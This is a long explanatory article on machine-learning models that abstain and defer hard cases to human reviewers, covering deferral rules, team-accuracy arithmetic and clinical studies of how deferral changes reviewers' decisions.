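# When a model abstains: how deferring hard cases changes the decisions of human reviewers

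## What is a decision flow in which the model can abstain?

In a decision flow with abstention, a machine-learning model, a program that has learned from past examples to predict an outcome, handles some cases and leaves the rest to people. Suppose a hospital runs such a model on 1,000 chest scans to look for lung tumours. The model gives an answer on 800 and abstains on the other 200, which a clinician reads. The hospital hopes this will make the model's answers more accurate, since it leaves out the hard scans, and save the clinician from reading all 1,000.

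A model abstains when it gives no prediction on a case, or hides the one it has made. It can abstain on a whole case or on part of one. When the decision then passes to a person, the abstention is called a deferral and the person is called the reviewer. The reviewer may be a clinician, a content moderator, a caseworker or a participant in a study. If a model defers 200 of 1,000 scans, those 200 are the deferred pool and the deferral rate is 20%. The coverage, which is the share of cases the model handles, is 80%.

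*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two reasons a model may abstain. A scan may be ambiguous, because similar scans sometimes show a tumour and sometimes do not, and more training data will not necessarily help. Or a scan may be novel, for example because a broken sensor produced an image unlike anything in the training data.

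### One deferred scan, step by step

Take one of the 200. The model turns the image into a score between 0 and 1, where a high number means that a tumour is likely, and this scan gets 0.46. The hospital has set a rule: below 0.2 the model reports no tumour, above 0.8 it reports a tumour, and anything in between goes to a clinician. (Where to put the thresholds is a problem of its own.)

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used a rule of this kind with a model that sorted photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti into those with an animal and those without. The rule deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test images to people, or just under 1%. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred, so the rule had selected images on which the model did not do much better than chance.

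The scan now joins a queue with the other 199. The clinician who works through that queue never sees the 800 easy scans. More of her scans are therefore unclear than on a normal day, and the proportion with a tumour may be well above or below the usual one.

The scan can reach the reviewer with or without a deferral message. The message can state that the model abstained, give a reason, and include the prediction the model would have made. Bondi and colleagues used four versions of the screen, which showed the fact of the deferral, the model's prediction, both, or neither.

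When she decides, she may have earlier scans, the patient's history or the option of ordering another test, none of which went into the score. The hospital enters one result in the patient's file, tumour or no tumour. Unless the file also records who made the decision, nobody can tell her 200 answers from the model's 800 or work out how well each performed.

### Who decides the other 800?

Whether a reviewer sees the cases the model keeps depends on the design. In a delegation flow, the design described so far, the model decides those cases and people decide the rest, so no reviewer looks at the 800 cases the model kept.

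In selective advice, a person decides every case. The clinician still reads all 1,000 scans. She sees the model's prediction for 800 of them, and the model withholds it for the other 200. Coverage here means the share of cases that come with advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied such a system with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure based on case descriptions. The model scored three possible causes separately (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), and a patient could have any combination of them, or none. The model could therefore abstain on part of a case. For example, the screen could show scores for two causes and, in place of the third, the words "the model defers to you".

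In a triage flow, the model sets how much human review each case gets. People read all 1,000 scans, but a single reader decides 800 of them and two readers review the other 200. Trials in breast screening have used a similar arrangement.

Published papers use the same term for these different designs. Bondi and colleagues and Jabbour and colleagues both write of "selective prediction", although the camera-trap system was built so that the model's answer would be final on 99% of images, and the hospital system left every treatment decision to the clinician. *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (2024) notes that systems can instead be sorted by who the primary decision-maker is, which is more helpful when the question concerns people. Technical researchers have had little reason to make this distinction. As *AI, Meet Human* (2024) observes, the setting in which models learn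 to abstain involves no formally defined interaction between person and machine, and the person simply acts after the model.

### Why findings do not transfer freely between designs

In a delegation flow, a confident but wrong prediction stands because nobody checks it. In selective advice, the clinician may catch the error, or she may follow it on a scan she would have read correctly alone. The same model can therefore do well in one design and badly in the other.

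People's effort also differs between delegation and assistance. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an online fact-checking experiment that covered both automation and assistance, and found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. A delegation flow largely avoids this loss of effort because people never see the confident cases. The best policy in the experiment automated the confident cases and gave people the uncertain ones together with the AI's prediction, but showing the predictions added almost nothing to the gain from automation. The model was still useful in this experiment, even though its advice added little, because it could decide the confident cases.

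The two flows also differ in what the reviewer knows about the model. Under selective advice, she sees its predictions all day and forms a view of how good they are. When a case has several parts, she also sees the scores the model did give next to the gap where it abstained. In a delegation flow, the reviewer may see only the model's abstentions.

Some outcomes can be measured in only one design. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make a series of personal-finance decisions with an AI adviser that either always advised or sometimes abstained, and measured how readily they accepted the advice they got. Acceptance of advice can't be measured in a delegation flow that hides the model's predictions. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would hold for decision aids, other datasets or reviewers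 with a different level of expertise.

### Counting the errors

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients have a tumour, and the delegation flow produces the following results. The figures are invented for illustration.

| | Scans | With a tumour | Missed | Without a tumour | Wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model decides | 800 | 60 | 3 | 740 | 37 |
| Clinician decides | 200 | 40 | 8 | 160 | 24 |
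| Whole flow | 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 900 | 61 |

The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that the decision-maker misses. The clinician misses 8 of 40 tumours, so her false negative rate is 20%. Her sensitivity, the share of tumours she finds, is 32 out of 40, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the decision-maker flags. She flags 24 of 160 healthy patients, so hers is 15%. Her specificity, the share of healthy patients she clears, is 136 out of 160, or 85%. The flow as a whole has a false negative rate of 11% and a false positive rate of about 6.8%.

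The model's false negative rate is 3 out of 60, and the clinician's is four times as high. This does not show that she is the worse reader, because she read the scans on which the model was most likely to fail. A fair comparison would require both to read the same scans.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can hide a change that matters to patients. The reviewer makes 32 errors on 200 scans, an accuracy of 84%. Suppose something about the flow makes her less likely to call a tumour, so that she misses 12 and wrongly flags 20. She still makes 32 errors, so her accuracy is still 84%, but her false negative rate has risen from 20% to 30%, and the flow as a whole now misses 15 tumours instead of 11. Whether that is worse depends on the condition. Jabbour and colleagues note that in acute respiratory failure, failing to treat may do more harm than treating unnecessarily.

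Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. Suppose the example used selective advice, so that the clinician sees the model's predictions but makes the decisions herself. Of the 800 scans that come with a prediction, 40 have a wrong one (the 3 misses and 37 false alarms in the table). If she would judge 30 of those 40 correctly on her own but only 22 after seeing the wrong prediction, automation bias accounts for the 8 additional errors. In the delegation flow, all 40 wrong predictions become final decisions.

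People may not notice when wrong suggestions influence them. Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, asked 108 participants to label short phrases as descriptions of a laptop or a jacket, with suggestions from what they believed was software. On ambiguous phrases, participants who got no suggestion were right 69% of the time, and those who got wrong suggestions were right 42% of the time. Yet 56% of the participants who got wrong suggestions reported that these had not influenced them. The researchers had scripted the suggestions to be wrong on every ambiguous phrase, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how much a real system would mislead people.

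### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea of letting a model abstain is much older than most of the systems that now use it. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject a pattern instead of classifying it, and related the error rate to the rejection rate. By the early 1990s, researchers were building working prototypes that included a human step. In *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems* (1992), Garris and Wilson of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sent doubtful hand-printed characters to a person who keyed them in. They expected this person, who could see some context, to transcribe each character correctly or declare it illegible. Rejecting more characters reduced errors but increased the keying that the machine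 was meant to remove.

Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1995) wanted a classifier for nuclear power plants that would answer "don't-know" when a transient, a sudden change in the plant's state, lay outside what it had learned. They describe an operator who monitors the plant and a classifier that helps with the diagnosis, which sounds more like selective advice than delegation. Papenmeier and colleagues trace the "I don't know" output to this line of work, but they describe such systems as usually running without human involvement and handing over the uncertain cases, which would be a delegation flow.

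*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) adopts the name selective classification for classifying with a reject option, and studies how much coverage a classifier must give up for higher accuracy. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applies the method to deep networks. The user sets a tolerable level of risk, and the classifier rejects as many cases as it must to stay within it.

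The reviewer is nearly absent from this theory. The standard formulation assigns a fixed penalty to each rejected case, whoever picks it up. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the errors of the person who takes over, and called this learning to defer. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but does poorly on the unpigmented kind. A model with an ordinary reject option would pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor does even worse on them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

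So in learning to defer, the model adapts to the person, who is assumed to stay the same. Madras and colleagues treat the human decision-maker as "a fixed, unknown black-box", and in their experiments they simulated three of them, one highly accurate, one strongly biased and one inconsistent across subgroups. In most later evaluations, researchers similarly take decisions that people made on every case without a model, and insert them wherever the model would have deferred. This relies on what we can call the unchanged-reviewer assumption, that a person judges a deferred case exactly as they would with no model in the workflow.

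In the hospital example, the assumption is that the clinician will miss the same 8 tumours in the deferred pool that she would have missed if the 200 scans had been mixed in with the other 800, with no message attached. That might be true, but she might also decide differently in the flow, because she no longer sees the easy scans in between and may know that a machine declined to answer on each scan she reads.

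## How does a model choose which cases to defer, and how is the gain calculated?

In the hospital example, the model deferred every scan with a score between 0.2 and 0.8 to the clinician. Researchers have proposed several rules for setting these two thresholds or replacing them with a better method. The rules differ mainly in how much they account for the reviewer, and the oldest rule doesn't account for the reviewer at all.

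### Chow's rule

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and d for a deferral. If the model gives its most likely answer a probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, because the answer will be wrong that often. The model should therefore defer when 1 − p is greater than d, which is the same as when p is below 1 − d.

If d = 0.2, five deferrals count as much as one error. The scan that scored 0.46 has a 54% chance of showing no tumour. Reporting "no tumour" would have an expected loss of 0.46, more than twice the loss from deferring, so the model defers the scan to the clinician. It answers only when the likelier of the two answers has a probability of at least 0.8, so it defers every score between 0.2 and 0.8, which is the hospital's rule. At d = 0.05, this range would widen to 0.05–0.95. At d = 0.5 or more, the model would never defer, because the likelier of two answers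 always has a probability of at least one half.

The same reasoning works when some errors are worse than others. If a missed tumour has a penalty of 5 and a false alarm has a penalty of 1, then for a scan with score s, the average penalty is 5s for answering "no tumour" and 1 − s for answering "tumour". With d still at 0.2, the model defers when both averages exceed 0.2, which happens when s is between 0.04 and 0.8. The model now needs 96% confidence to clear a patient, but only 80% to flag one.

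This method relies on accurate probabilities. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to answers that are right 75% of the time will keep scans it should defer. The single penalty d also has to cover both the clinician's time and her possible errors, so deferring a scan that nearly all clinicians read correctly carries the same penalty as deferring one that most of them misread.

### A band of scores, fitted to data

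Bondi and colleagues chose their thresholds using a set of camera-trap images for which they had the model's scores, the correct labels, and labels that volunteers had given earlier. For any pair of thresholds, they could count how many images fell in the band between them, and how many answers would be right overall if the volunteers' labels replaced the model's in that band. They chose the pair with the highest accuracy among those that deferred no more than a set share of the images. A computer can find this pair by trying every pair on a grid.

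The cap on the deferral rate represents the amount of human work the organisation can support. It has much the same effect as d, the penalty per deferral in Chow's rule, since raising d also reduces the number of deferrals. The band of deferred scores need not be symmetrical. If the volunteers are better than the model at scores between 0.3 and 0.6 and worse everywhere else, the band will run from 0.3 to 0.6.

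On the tuning data, individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of images and the model on 97.2%. An ideal rule, which chose the right answer whenever either of them gave it, would have reached 99.4%. A band can't get close to that because some of the model's errors have very high or very low scores, and the model gets a great many other images right with scores just as extreme.

### Comparing the model's error with a person's

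Deferring a case gains nothing if people do no better on it than the model, as with the unpigmented melanomas. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) therefore predicted both the model's error and people's error on each case. Their algorithm checked retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels caused by high blood sugar, and decided whether the patient needed to see a specialist.

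They trained two more small networks on the same images. One predicted whether doctors would disagree about an image, as a stand-in for human error. The other predicted whether the algorithm would disagree with the doctors' grades. Each image's score was the doctors' predicted error minus the algorithm's, and the algorithm kept the images with the highest scores. Suppose the algorithm has a 30% chance of error on an image. If doctors have a 10% chance, the score is −20 points and the image should go to a doctor. If doctors have a 40% chance, the score is +10 points and the algorithm should keep the image, although Chow's rule with d = 0.2 would have deferred it.

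Doctors alone had an error rate of roughly 5.5%, the algorithm alone 4%, and the best division of the images between them 3.5%. Doctors were less likely than the algorithm to err on only about 5% of the images, which leaves little room for routing alone to reduce errors. But Raghu and colleagues also held the total number of doctors' grades fixed, so every image the algorithm took over freed a grade for an image that doctors still read. In the hospital example, five clinicians would read each of the 200 deferred scans. Part of the improvement comes from those extra opinions, and a hospital that introduced deferral to save reading time would not get that part.

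Raghu and colleagues also tried sorting the images by the algorithm's uncertainty alone, without predicting human error. This still beat doctors alone and the algorithm alone, though by less than when they included that prediction. The gain was much larger when they sorted by the true error probabilities, which nobody would have in practice, so the weak point was predicting who would err on which image.

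### Learning to defer

In the method just described, the classifier's training takes no account of the doctors. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, argue that this wastes capacity. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. The expert classifies every case in the larger group correctly. A classifier trained on all the cases will probably draw a line that fits neither group well. If it could ignore the larger group and leave it to the expert, it could separate the classes in the smaller one.

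The best possible rule, when all errors cost the same and the person's time is free, is to defer when the person's chance of being right on a case is at least as high as the model's. The difficulty is to train a network that follows this rule and learns the task at the same time. Mozannar and Sontag give the network one additional output. For the lung scans there would be three outputs, "tumour", "no tumour" and "defer", and the network turns them into three positive numbers that add up to 1. Write q(y) for the number on the correct label, q(defer) for the number on deferral, and m for the answer a person gave on that training case. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is then

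loss = −log q(y) − [m = y] × log q(defer)

where [m = y] equals 1 if the person was right and 0 if the person was wrong.

When the person was wrong, the second term disappears, leaving the ordinary loss for training a classifier. The network can reduce this loss only by putting more weight on the correct label. When the person was right, the network can also reduce the loss by putting more weight on deferral. The correct label and deferral then compete for weight because the outputs must add up to 1.

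Over many similar cases, the outputs become proportional to the probability of each label and the person's chance of being right. If clinicians correctly read 80% of scans like the one that scored 0.46, the three quantities are 0.46 for "tumour", 0.54 for "no tumour" and 0.80 for "defer". Dividing each by their sum, 1.80, gives outputs of about 0.26, 0.30 and 0.44, so the model defers. If clinicians correctly read only 50% of such scans, the outputs become about 0.31, 0.36 and 0.33. The label probabilities are unchanged, but the model now reports "no tumour" because that answer has a 54% chance of being right, slightly better than the clinician's 50%.

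Mozannar and Sontag call the loss consistent, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising it leads to the same choices as the best possible rule. Because real networks have limits, Mozannar and Sontag add a weight α to the first term on cases the person got right. With a weight below 1, training puts less emphasis on learning those cases. In a test on artificial data, with linear classifiers and an expert who was good at one of two groups, setting the weight to 0 was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than comparing confidences. The advantage can also be large when training data are scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who recognised five of ten classes perfectly, their method reached 70% accuracy, while comparing confidences reached 62%.

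The calculation can easily include a fixed penalty for the person's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives the penalty for a deferral as α × (1 if the expert is wrong, 0 if not) + β, where α here is the weight on the expert's errors and β is the penalty for consulting the expert at all. Dropping the first term leaves only a constant, which gives Chow's rule again. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) note in *To Ask or Not to Ask* that most of the literature sets α to 1 and β to 0, which amounts to treating reviewers' time as free.

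When the organisation caps deferrals instead of setting a price for them, the best policy is to rank cases by how much a person would reduce the expected error, then defer from the top of the list until the cap is reached or deferring no longer reduces the error. Pugnana and colleagues prove this for a broader family of systems, in which an expert's input can also feed into a second model and ordinary deferral is a special case. In practice, according to *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), developers compute a confidence score for each case and set the threshold on held-out data to achieve the intended coverage, which tends to defer rare classes more often than common ones when the data are imbalanced.

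### The team-accuracy formula

Whatever the rule, the accuracy of a delegation flow is a weighted average:

team accuracy = coverage × model accuracy on kept cases + deferral rate × human accuracy on deferred cases

The table of hospital results in the previous section did not show how the clinician would have done on the model's 800 scans, or how the model would have done on hers, so comparing them requires new figures, which are also invented. Of 1,000 cases, 800 are easy and 200 are hard. The model gets 96% of the easy cases and 66% of the hard ones right. People get 90% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones right.

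| | 800 easy cases | 200 hard cases | Right out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 768 | 132 | 900 |
| People alone | 720 | 160 | 880 |
| Delegation flow, people at 80% on hard cases | 768 | 160 | 928 |
| Delegation flow, people at 73% | 768 | 146 | 914 |
| Delegation flow, people at 66% | 768 | 132 | 900 |

The flow gets 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 80% = 92.8%, better than either party alone, even though the people are worse than the model overall. The model's decisions on the 800 easy cases are the same with or without deferral, so the gain over the model alone comes entirely from the deferred pool:

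gain over the model alone = deferral rate × (human accuracy − model accuracy, both on deferred cases)

Here that is 0.2 × 14 points, or 2.8 points, which is 28 cases.

Now suppose that something about the flow lowers people's accuracy on the 200 hard cases from 80% to 73%. The flow then gets 914 cases right, which halves its gain over the model alone. At 66% the gain is gone, even though people still review 200 cases. Their accuracy on the hard cases would have to fall below 56% before the flow did worse than the 880 that people get right without the model. A manager who compares the new system with the old all-human one could therefore conclude that deferral works well when the model would do better by itself.

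Counting reviewers' time reduces the net gain further. If the time spent on one deferral counts as a twentieth of an error, the 200 deferrals count as 10 errors. At 73%, the net gain falls from 14 cases to 4.

The same formula can be applied to published results. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on small photographs of ten kinds of object, using labels from about fifty online workers per photograph. They simulated a person by drawing one of those labels at random, which was right 95.2% of the time. The team's accuracy was 96.3% with the learned rule and 95.1% with the comparison of confidences. But coverage was 52% with the learned rule and 79% with the comparison, so the learned rule sent more than twice as many images to people. The model was right on 99.2% of the images it kept under the learned rule. Using these figures in the formula gives the simulated person an accuracy of about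 93% on the deferred images, a little below the figure for all images, as one would expect if the deferred images were harder.

The formula doesn't measure how errors are spread across groups. In another experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had a model and a simulated moderator classify tweets as hateful, offensive or neither, and measured how much more often harmless tweets were flagged when they were written in African-American English. The gap was 0.23 for the model alone, 0.03 for the moderator alone, and 0.45 when the two were combined by comparing their confidences. Deferring to a nearly even-handed moderator therefore produced less even-handed decisions than using the model alone, and the team's accuracy did not reveal this.

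The other is what the parties could have achieved by pooling what they know. Pugnana and colleagues construct a task whose four possible answers depend on two yes-or-no facts. The model knows one fact and the expert knows the other. Each can narrow the answer to two options and guess, so half the answers are right however the cases are divided between them. Someone with both facts would always be right. A delegation flow can pick the better judge for a case, but it does not combine the two judgements.

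### Where the unchanged-reviewer assumption comes in

The human accuracy in the formula should be the accuracy of people working in the flow. Under the unchanged-reviewer assumption, researchers can use a figure from people working without a model instead:

human accuracy on deferred cases, in the flow = human accuracy on the same cases, with no model

The assumption allows for deferred cases being hard. In the example, people get 90% of the easy cases right and 80% of the hard ones, and the calculation uses 80%. The assumption rules out any further change in accuracy caused by deferral itself, whether a drop from 80% to 73% or a rise to 85%.

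Later theoretical work, like that of Madras and colleagues, treats the human decision-maker as fixed. Mozannar and Sontag model the expert's answer as a random draw whose probabilities depend on the case and its true label but not on the deferral rule. The rule can therefore change which cases the expert gets but not how the expert judges them. The 2024 work on consistent losses defines an expert as "a fixed predictor", and Pugnana and colleagues do the same. Assuming a fixed expert makes the mathematics tractable, because otherwise every change to the rule would also change the labels from which the rule is learned.

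If the assumption fails, both the estimated gain and the thresholds for deferring are wrong. A model that has learned from people's ordinary decisions will defer a case when they have an 80% chance of being right and the model has a 75% chance. But if their chance is only 73% when they review deferred cases, the model should have kept that case. Chow's rule largely avoids this problem because the person enters it only as part of d.

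Raghu and colleagues allowed a doctor's error to depend on how much effort the case gets, and pointed out that it would also change if doctors could see the algorithm's prediction. To avoid modelling that effect, they used the average of randomly drawn grades that doctors had already given. They therefore needed no assumption about how doctors would use the algorithm's advice, but they still assumed that doctors' judgement would otherwise stay the same.

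### How retrospective studies build it in

Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023) made a typical calculation for a delegation flow in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*. They used 414 chest X-rays from 115 patients with acute respiratory failure at one hospital. Nine physicians had each read between 123 and 414 of the X-rays for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a lung condition that kills about 40% of those who develop it, and rated each image from 1 (certainly absent) to 8 (certainly present). The researchers converted the AI model's output to the same scale and counted it as uncertain from 3.5 up to 5.5, a fixed band around the middle that was not fitted to the physicians' strengths.

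The researchers simulated deferral by keeping the AI model's answer where it was certain and substituting the physician's existing rating where it was uncertain. The model deferred 20.8% of the images. On those, physicians were right 69.8% of the time and the model 59.6%. The formula gives an expected gain over the model alone of 0.208 × 10.2 points, or about 2.1 points, which is close to the reported rise in accuracy from 84.7% to 86.9%. Physicians alone scored 80.8%.

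The confidence intervals for the flow and for the model alone overlap a good deal, and "right" here means agreement with the majority of the other physicians who read the image. A bigger weakness is that the physicians rated a mix of clear and unclear images, none of which a model had passed on to them. In the proposed flow, a physician would see only the fifth of images that the model could not settle. Farzaneh and colleagues describe their study as retrospective and hypothetical. They also mention that physicians might have rated their certainty differently had they known they could hand doubtful cases to the AI model, which is the same concern with the roles reversed.

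Calculating the gain from selective advice requires human decisions made both with and without the advice. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023), 40 clinicians each checked 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI model's advice and once without, at least two weeks apart. Advice raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Across the 8,000 pairs of diagnoses, 833 changed from wrong to right with the advice and 132 changed from right to wrong. When the model's output was between roughly 0.05 and 0.53, clinicians did worse with the advice than without it.

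Wang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to find the range of outputs in which advice was more likely to mislead than to correct, and proposed hiding the advice in that range. They then simulated a third round, using each clinician's diagnosis from the assisted round for scans where the advice would be shown and from the unassisted round for scans where it would be hidden. They estimated that hiding the advice would cut automation bias by 41.7%, or about 55 of the 132 misleading events.

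This estimate relies on the unchanged-reviewer assumption in two places. Where advice is hidden, it assumes clinicians decide as they did in a round without advice, although they would now notice a gap where advice usually appears. Where advice is shown, it assumes they respond as they did when they got advice on every case, although they might trust it more once they know the doubtful advice has been removed. The researchers also used the same 8,000 pairs to choose the range and estimate the benefit, which tends to overstate the benefit. Hiding advice also prevents some corrections, so the 41.7% reduction applies only to misleading events, not to errors overall.

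Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, point out that Wang and colleagues did not assess the effect on overall performance, and set out to do so for emergency patients at two hospitals. They took clinicians' decisions from stored records and wrote rules to simulate when a clinician would change them. The simulated clinician always accepted a prediction for certain patients, such as elderly ones, and 20% of the time for the rest, but only if the prediction was worse than her own assessment. When the AI model outperformed the clinicians, hiding its doubtful predictions still left the clinicians and model together performing better than the clinicians alone.

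This simulation models human behaviour more explicitly than the other studies do, and its rules draw on earlier research into how clinicians respond to computer alerts. In the simulation, however, a clinician who gets no prediction still makes the decision in the record, and hiding more predictions doesn't change how readily she accepts the ones she sees. Brown and colleagues present the simulation as a way to screen ideas before a costly trial, and say that the effects on trust and decision-making would need more research before anyone hid real predictions.

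### Why stored labels cannot test the assumption

Each case in a retrospective study has one relevant human decision, made without a model. Testing the assumption would require comparing it with a second decision, made by a reviewer after the model had deferred the case. The data contain no such decisions, and a larger dataset would only measure the decisions made without a model more precisely.

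In the worked example, suppose two hospitals have the same model, the same 1,000 cases and the same stored labels. Once reviewers are working with the model, they would still get 80% of the deferred cases right at the first hospital, but only 73% at the second. A retrospective study would report 928 correct decisions at both, because it uses only the stored labels and the model's outputs. The true figure at the second hospital is 914, and no analysis of the stored data would reveal the difference. Splitting the data into training and test sets doesn't help, because the labels in both come from people who worked without the model.

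Bondi and colleagues make the same point about studies that collect new labels from online workers. If the workers do not know that a model has deferred the case and do not see its prediction, their answers are the same kind of data as historical labels.

Stored labels show how accurate people were on the deferred cases without a model, and how accurate the model would have been on the same cases. The difference is the margin by which people's accuracy could fall before deferral no longer improved accuracy. In the study by Farzaneh and colleagues, this margin is about 10 percentage points, on a deferred pool of about 86 X-rays.

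## Do reviewers judge deferred cases as they would without a model?

In a selective-advice study, Jabbour and colleagues compared hospital clinicians' decisions when the model abstained with their decisions when they had no AI. Stored labels do not allow this comparison. The clinicians made the right treatment decision 55% of the time when the model abstained and 62% of the time without AI, a difference that chance could explain. But when the model abstained, they also failed to treat 42% of the patients who needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI.

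### How the experiment worked

In acute respiratory failure, the lungs suddenly stop supplying the blood with enough oxygen or clearing enough carbon dioxide. Each of the three causes in the study has its own treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics (drugs that rid the body of excess fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A clinician who misses a cause will often fail to treat it.

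The researchers wrote up 45 real patients from one hospital, with a short history, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray for each. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's medical record and rated how likely each cause was, and the researchers treated the physicians' average rating as the correct answer.

Each of the 259 clinicians worked through nine patients, the first three without AI. The survey then introduced a decision-support tool and randomly assigned each clinician one of two versions for the other six patients. For 125 clinicians, the tool gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of the three causes. For the other 134, it replaced some of the scores with the message "the model defers to you". For every patient, the clinicians rated the likelihood of each cause, chose treatments and rated how difficult the case was.

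The researchers took care to explain what a deferral meant. They demonstrated the tool on a street photograph, where it looked for a car, a crosswalk and a person crossing. Clinicians in the abstention group were then asked what a deferral meant, and could continue only if they chose the answer saying that the patient may or may not have the condition and that they should judge for themselves.

The main results concern only the predictions that the second version withheld. About 11% of these were correct. The first group saw them, while the second group saw the deferral message instead. The baseline comes from the cases without AI and covers the same patients and causes.

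### What the clinicians did

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Mostly wrong advice | Model abstains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negative rate | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 12 points, a statistically significant drop and a clear case of automation bias. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by the same team, systematically biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 points, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

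Abstention recovered 5 of the 12 points. The remaining gap, 55% against 62%, is not statistically significant, but the intervals around these estimates span roughly 20 points, so the data are consistent both with no loss in clinicians' accuracy and with a loss large enough to matter.

In 100 decisions where the patient needed the treatment and 100 where the patient did not, clinicians without AI would miss 31 needed treatments and give 40 unneeded ones, for a total of 71 errors. With the wrong advice, they would miss 41 and give 55 unneeded ones, for a total of 96. With abstention, they would miss 42 and give 41 unneeded ones, for a total of 83. Abstention therefore removes about half of the additional errors that the wrong advice caused, and nearly all of the additional errors that remain are missed treatments.

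(The accuracy figures in the table are slightly lower than these counts imply, because the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each outcome.)

The rise in false positives with wrong advice is statistically significant, and so is the rise in false negatives with abstention. The second result is the study's main evidence against the assumption that reviewers judge deferred cases as they would without a model. A developer who had only the clinicians' decisions without AI would have expected hiding the wrong advice to bring the false negative rate back from 41% to 31%, but the rate did not fall. The developer would also have expected accuracy to recover by 12 points, more than twice the recovery in the experiment.

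Clinicians who saw only some of the scores used them about as well as clinicians who saw every score. On the predictions that both groups saw, 91% of which were correct, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw every score and 83% in the group that saw only some. Wang and colleagues had to assume this in their simulation with knee scans, and that part of their assumption held up reasonably well here.

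### What changed from the August 2025 version

The August 2025 version of the paper led with diagnoses. On the withheld predictions, diagnostic accuracy was 66% without AI, 56% with wrong advice and 64% with abstention. The latest version makes treatment the main outcome, which makes abstention look less effective, because it restored nearly all of the diagnostic accuracy lost to wrong advice but less than half of the lost treatment accuracy.

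The treatment figures have also changed slightly. In August, accuracy was 64%, 53% and 58%, and the false positive rate was 38%, 53% and 40%. The relative increase in missed treatments is about 35% in both versions. The August abstract also gave an 18% increase in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The 95% interval for treatment accuracy without AI, on the predictions that both groups later saw, widened from 70%–82% in August to 63%–86% in the latest analysis. The latest version also adds a comparison between clinicians who had used AI before and those who had not.

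### Did training or experience with AI matter?

The sample included 191 physicians and 66 physician assistants and nurse practitioners, whose medical training is shorter. The August version gives the following treatment accuracy for each group on the withheld predictions.

| | No AI | Mostly wrong advice | Model abstains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician assistants and nurse practitioners | 68% | 51% | 63% |
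| Physicians | 63% | 54% | 56% |

Wrong advice put the clinicians with less training 17 points below their own baseline and the physicians 9 points below theirs. When the model abstained instead, the first group did 12 points better, but the physicians did only 2 points better and remained 7 points below their baseline. The physicians may have gained less from having the advice hidden because they followed it less, but that does not explain why they stayed below their baseline when they saw no advice.

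A cautious researcher might not base a policy on these numbers. The paper reports them as exploratory because the groups were too small for significance tests. The smaller group had 66 people, so its intervals are about 26 points wide. That group also did better than the physicians without AI, which is more likely noise than a real advantage.

About 30% of the clinicians had used AI before. On the predictions that both groups saw, their treatment accuracy was 77% without AI, 82% with every score and 85% with some withheld. For clinicians who had not used AI before, it was 76%, 80% and 82%. Clinicians with and without AI experience found the cases slightly harder when the model abstained. Experience with AI therefore made little difference to how clinicians used the advice they saw, or to how hard they found the cases.

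### Why might abstention lead to missed treatments?

Jabbour and colleagues offer three explanations. They did not design the experiment to distinguish between them, but each explanation's predictions can be partly checked against the published figures.

Clinicians may have read the abstention as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. Many alarms and screening tools give no alert when they find nothing. That inference would have been unreliable here, because in the August version the most common true answer accounted for only 53.5% of the withheld predictions, so the condition was present about as often as it was absent.

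If clinicians took abstention to mean "no disease", they would diagnose the condition less often in both sick and healthy patients, and the August figures fit this. When the model abstained, clinicians identified the condition in 54% of the patients who had it, compared with 61% without AI. They also wrongly diagnosed it in 21% of the patients who did not have it, compared with 27% without AI. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well they told the sick from the healthy, was almost the same, at 33 points with abstention and 34 without AI.

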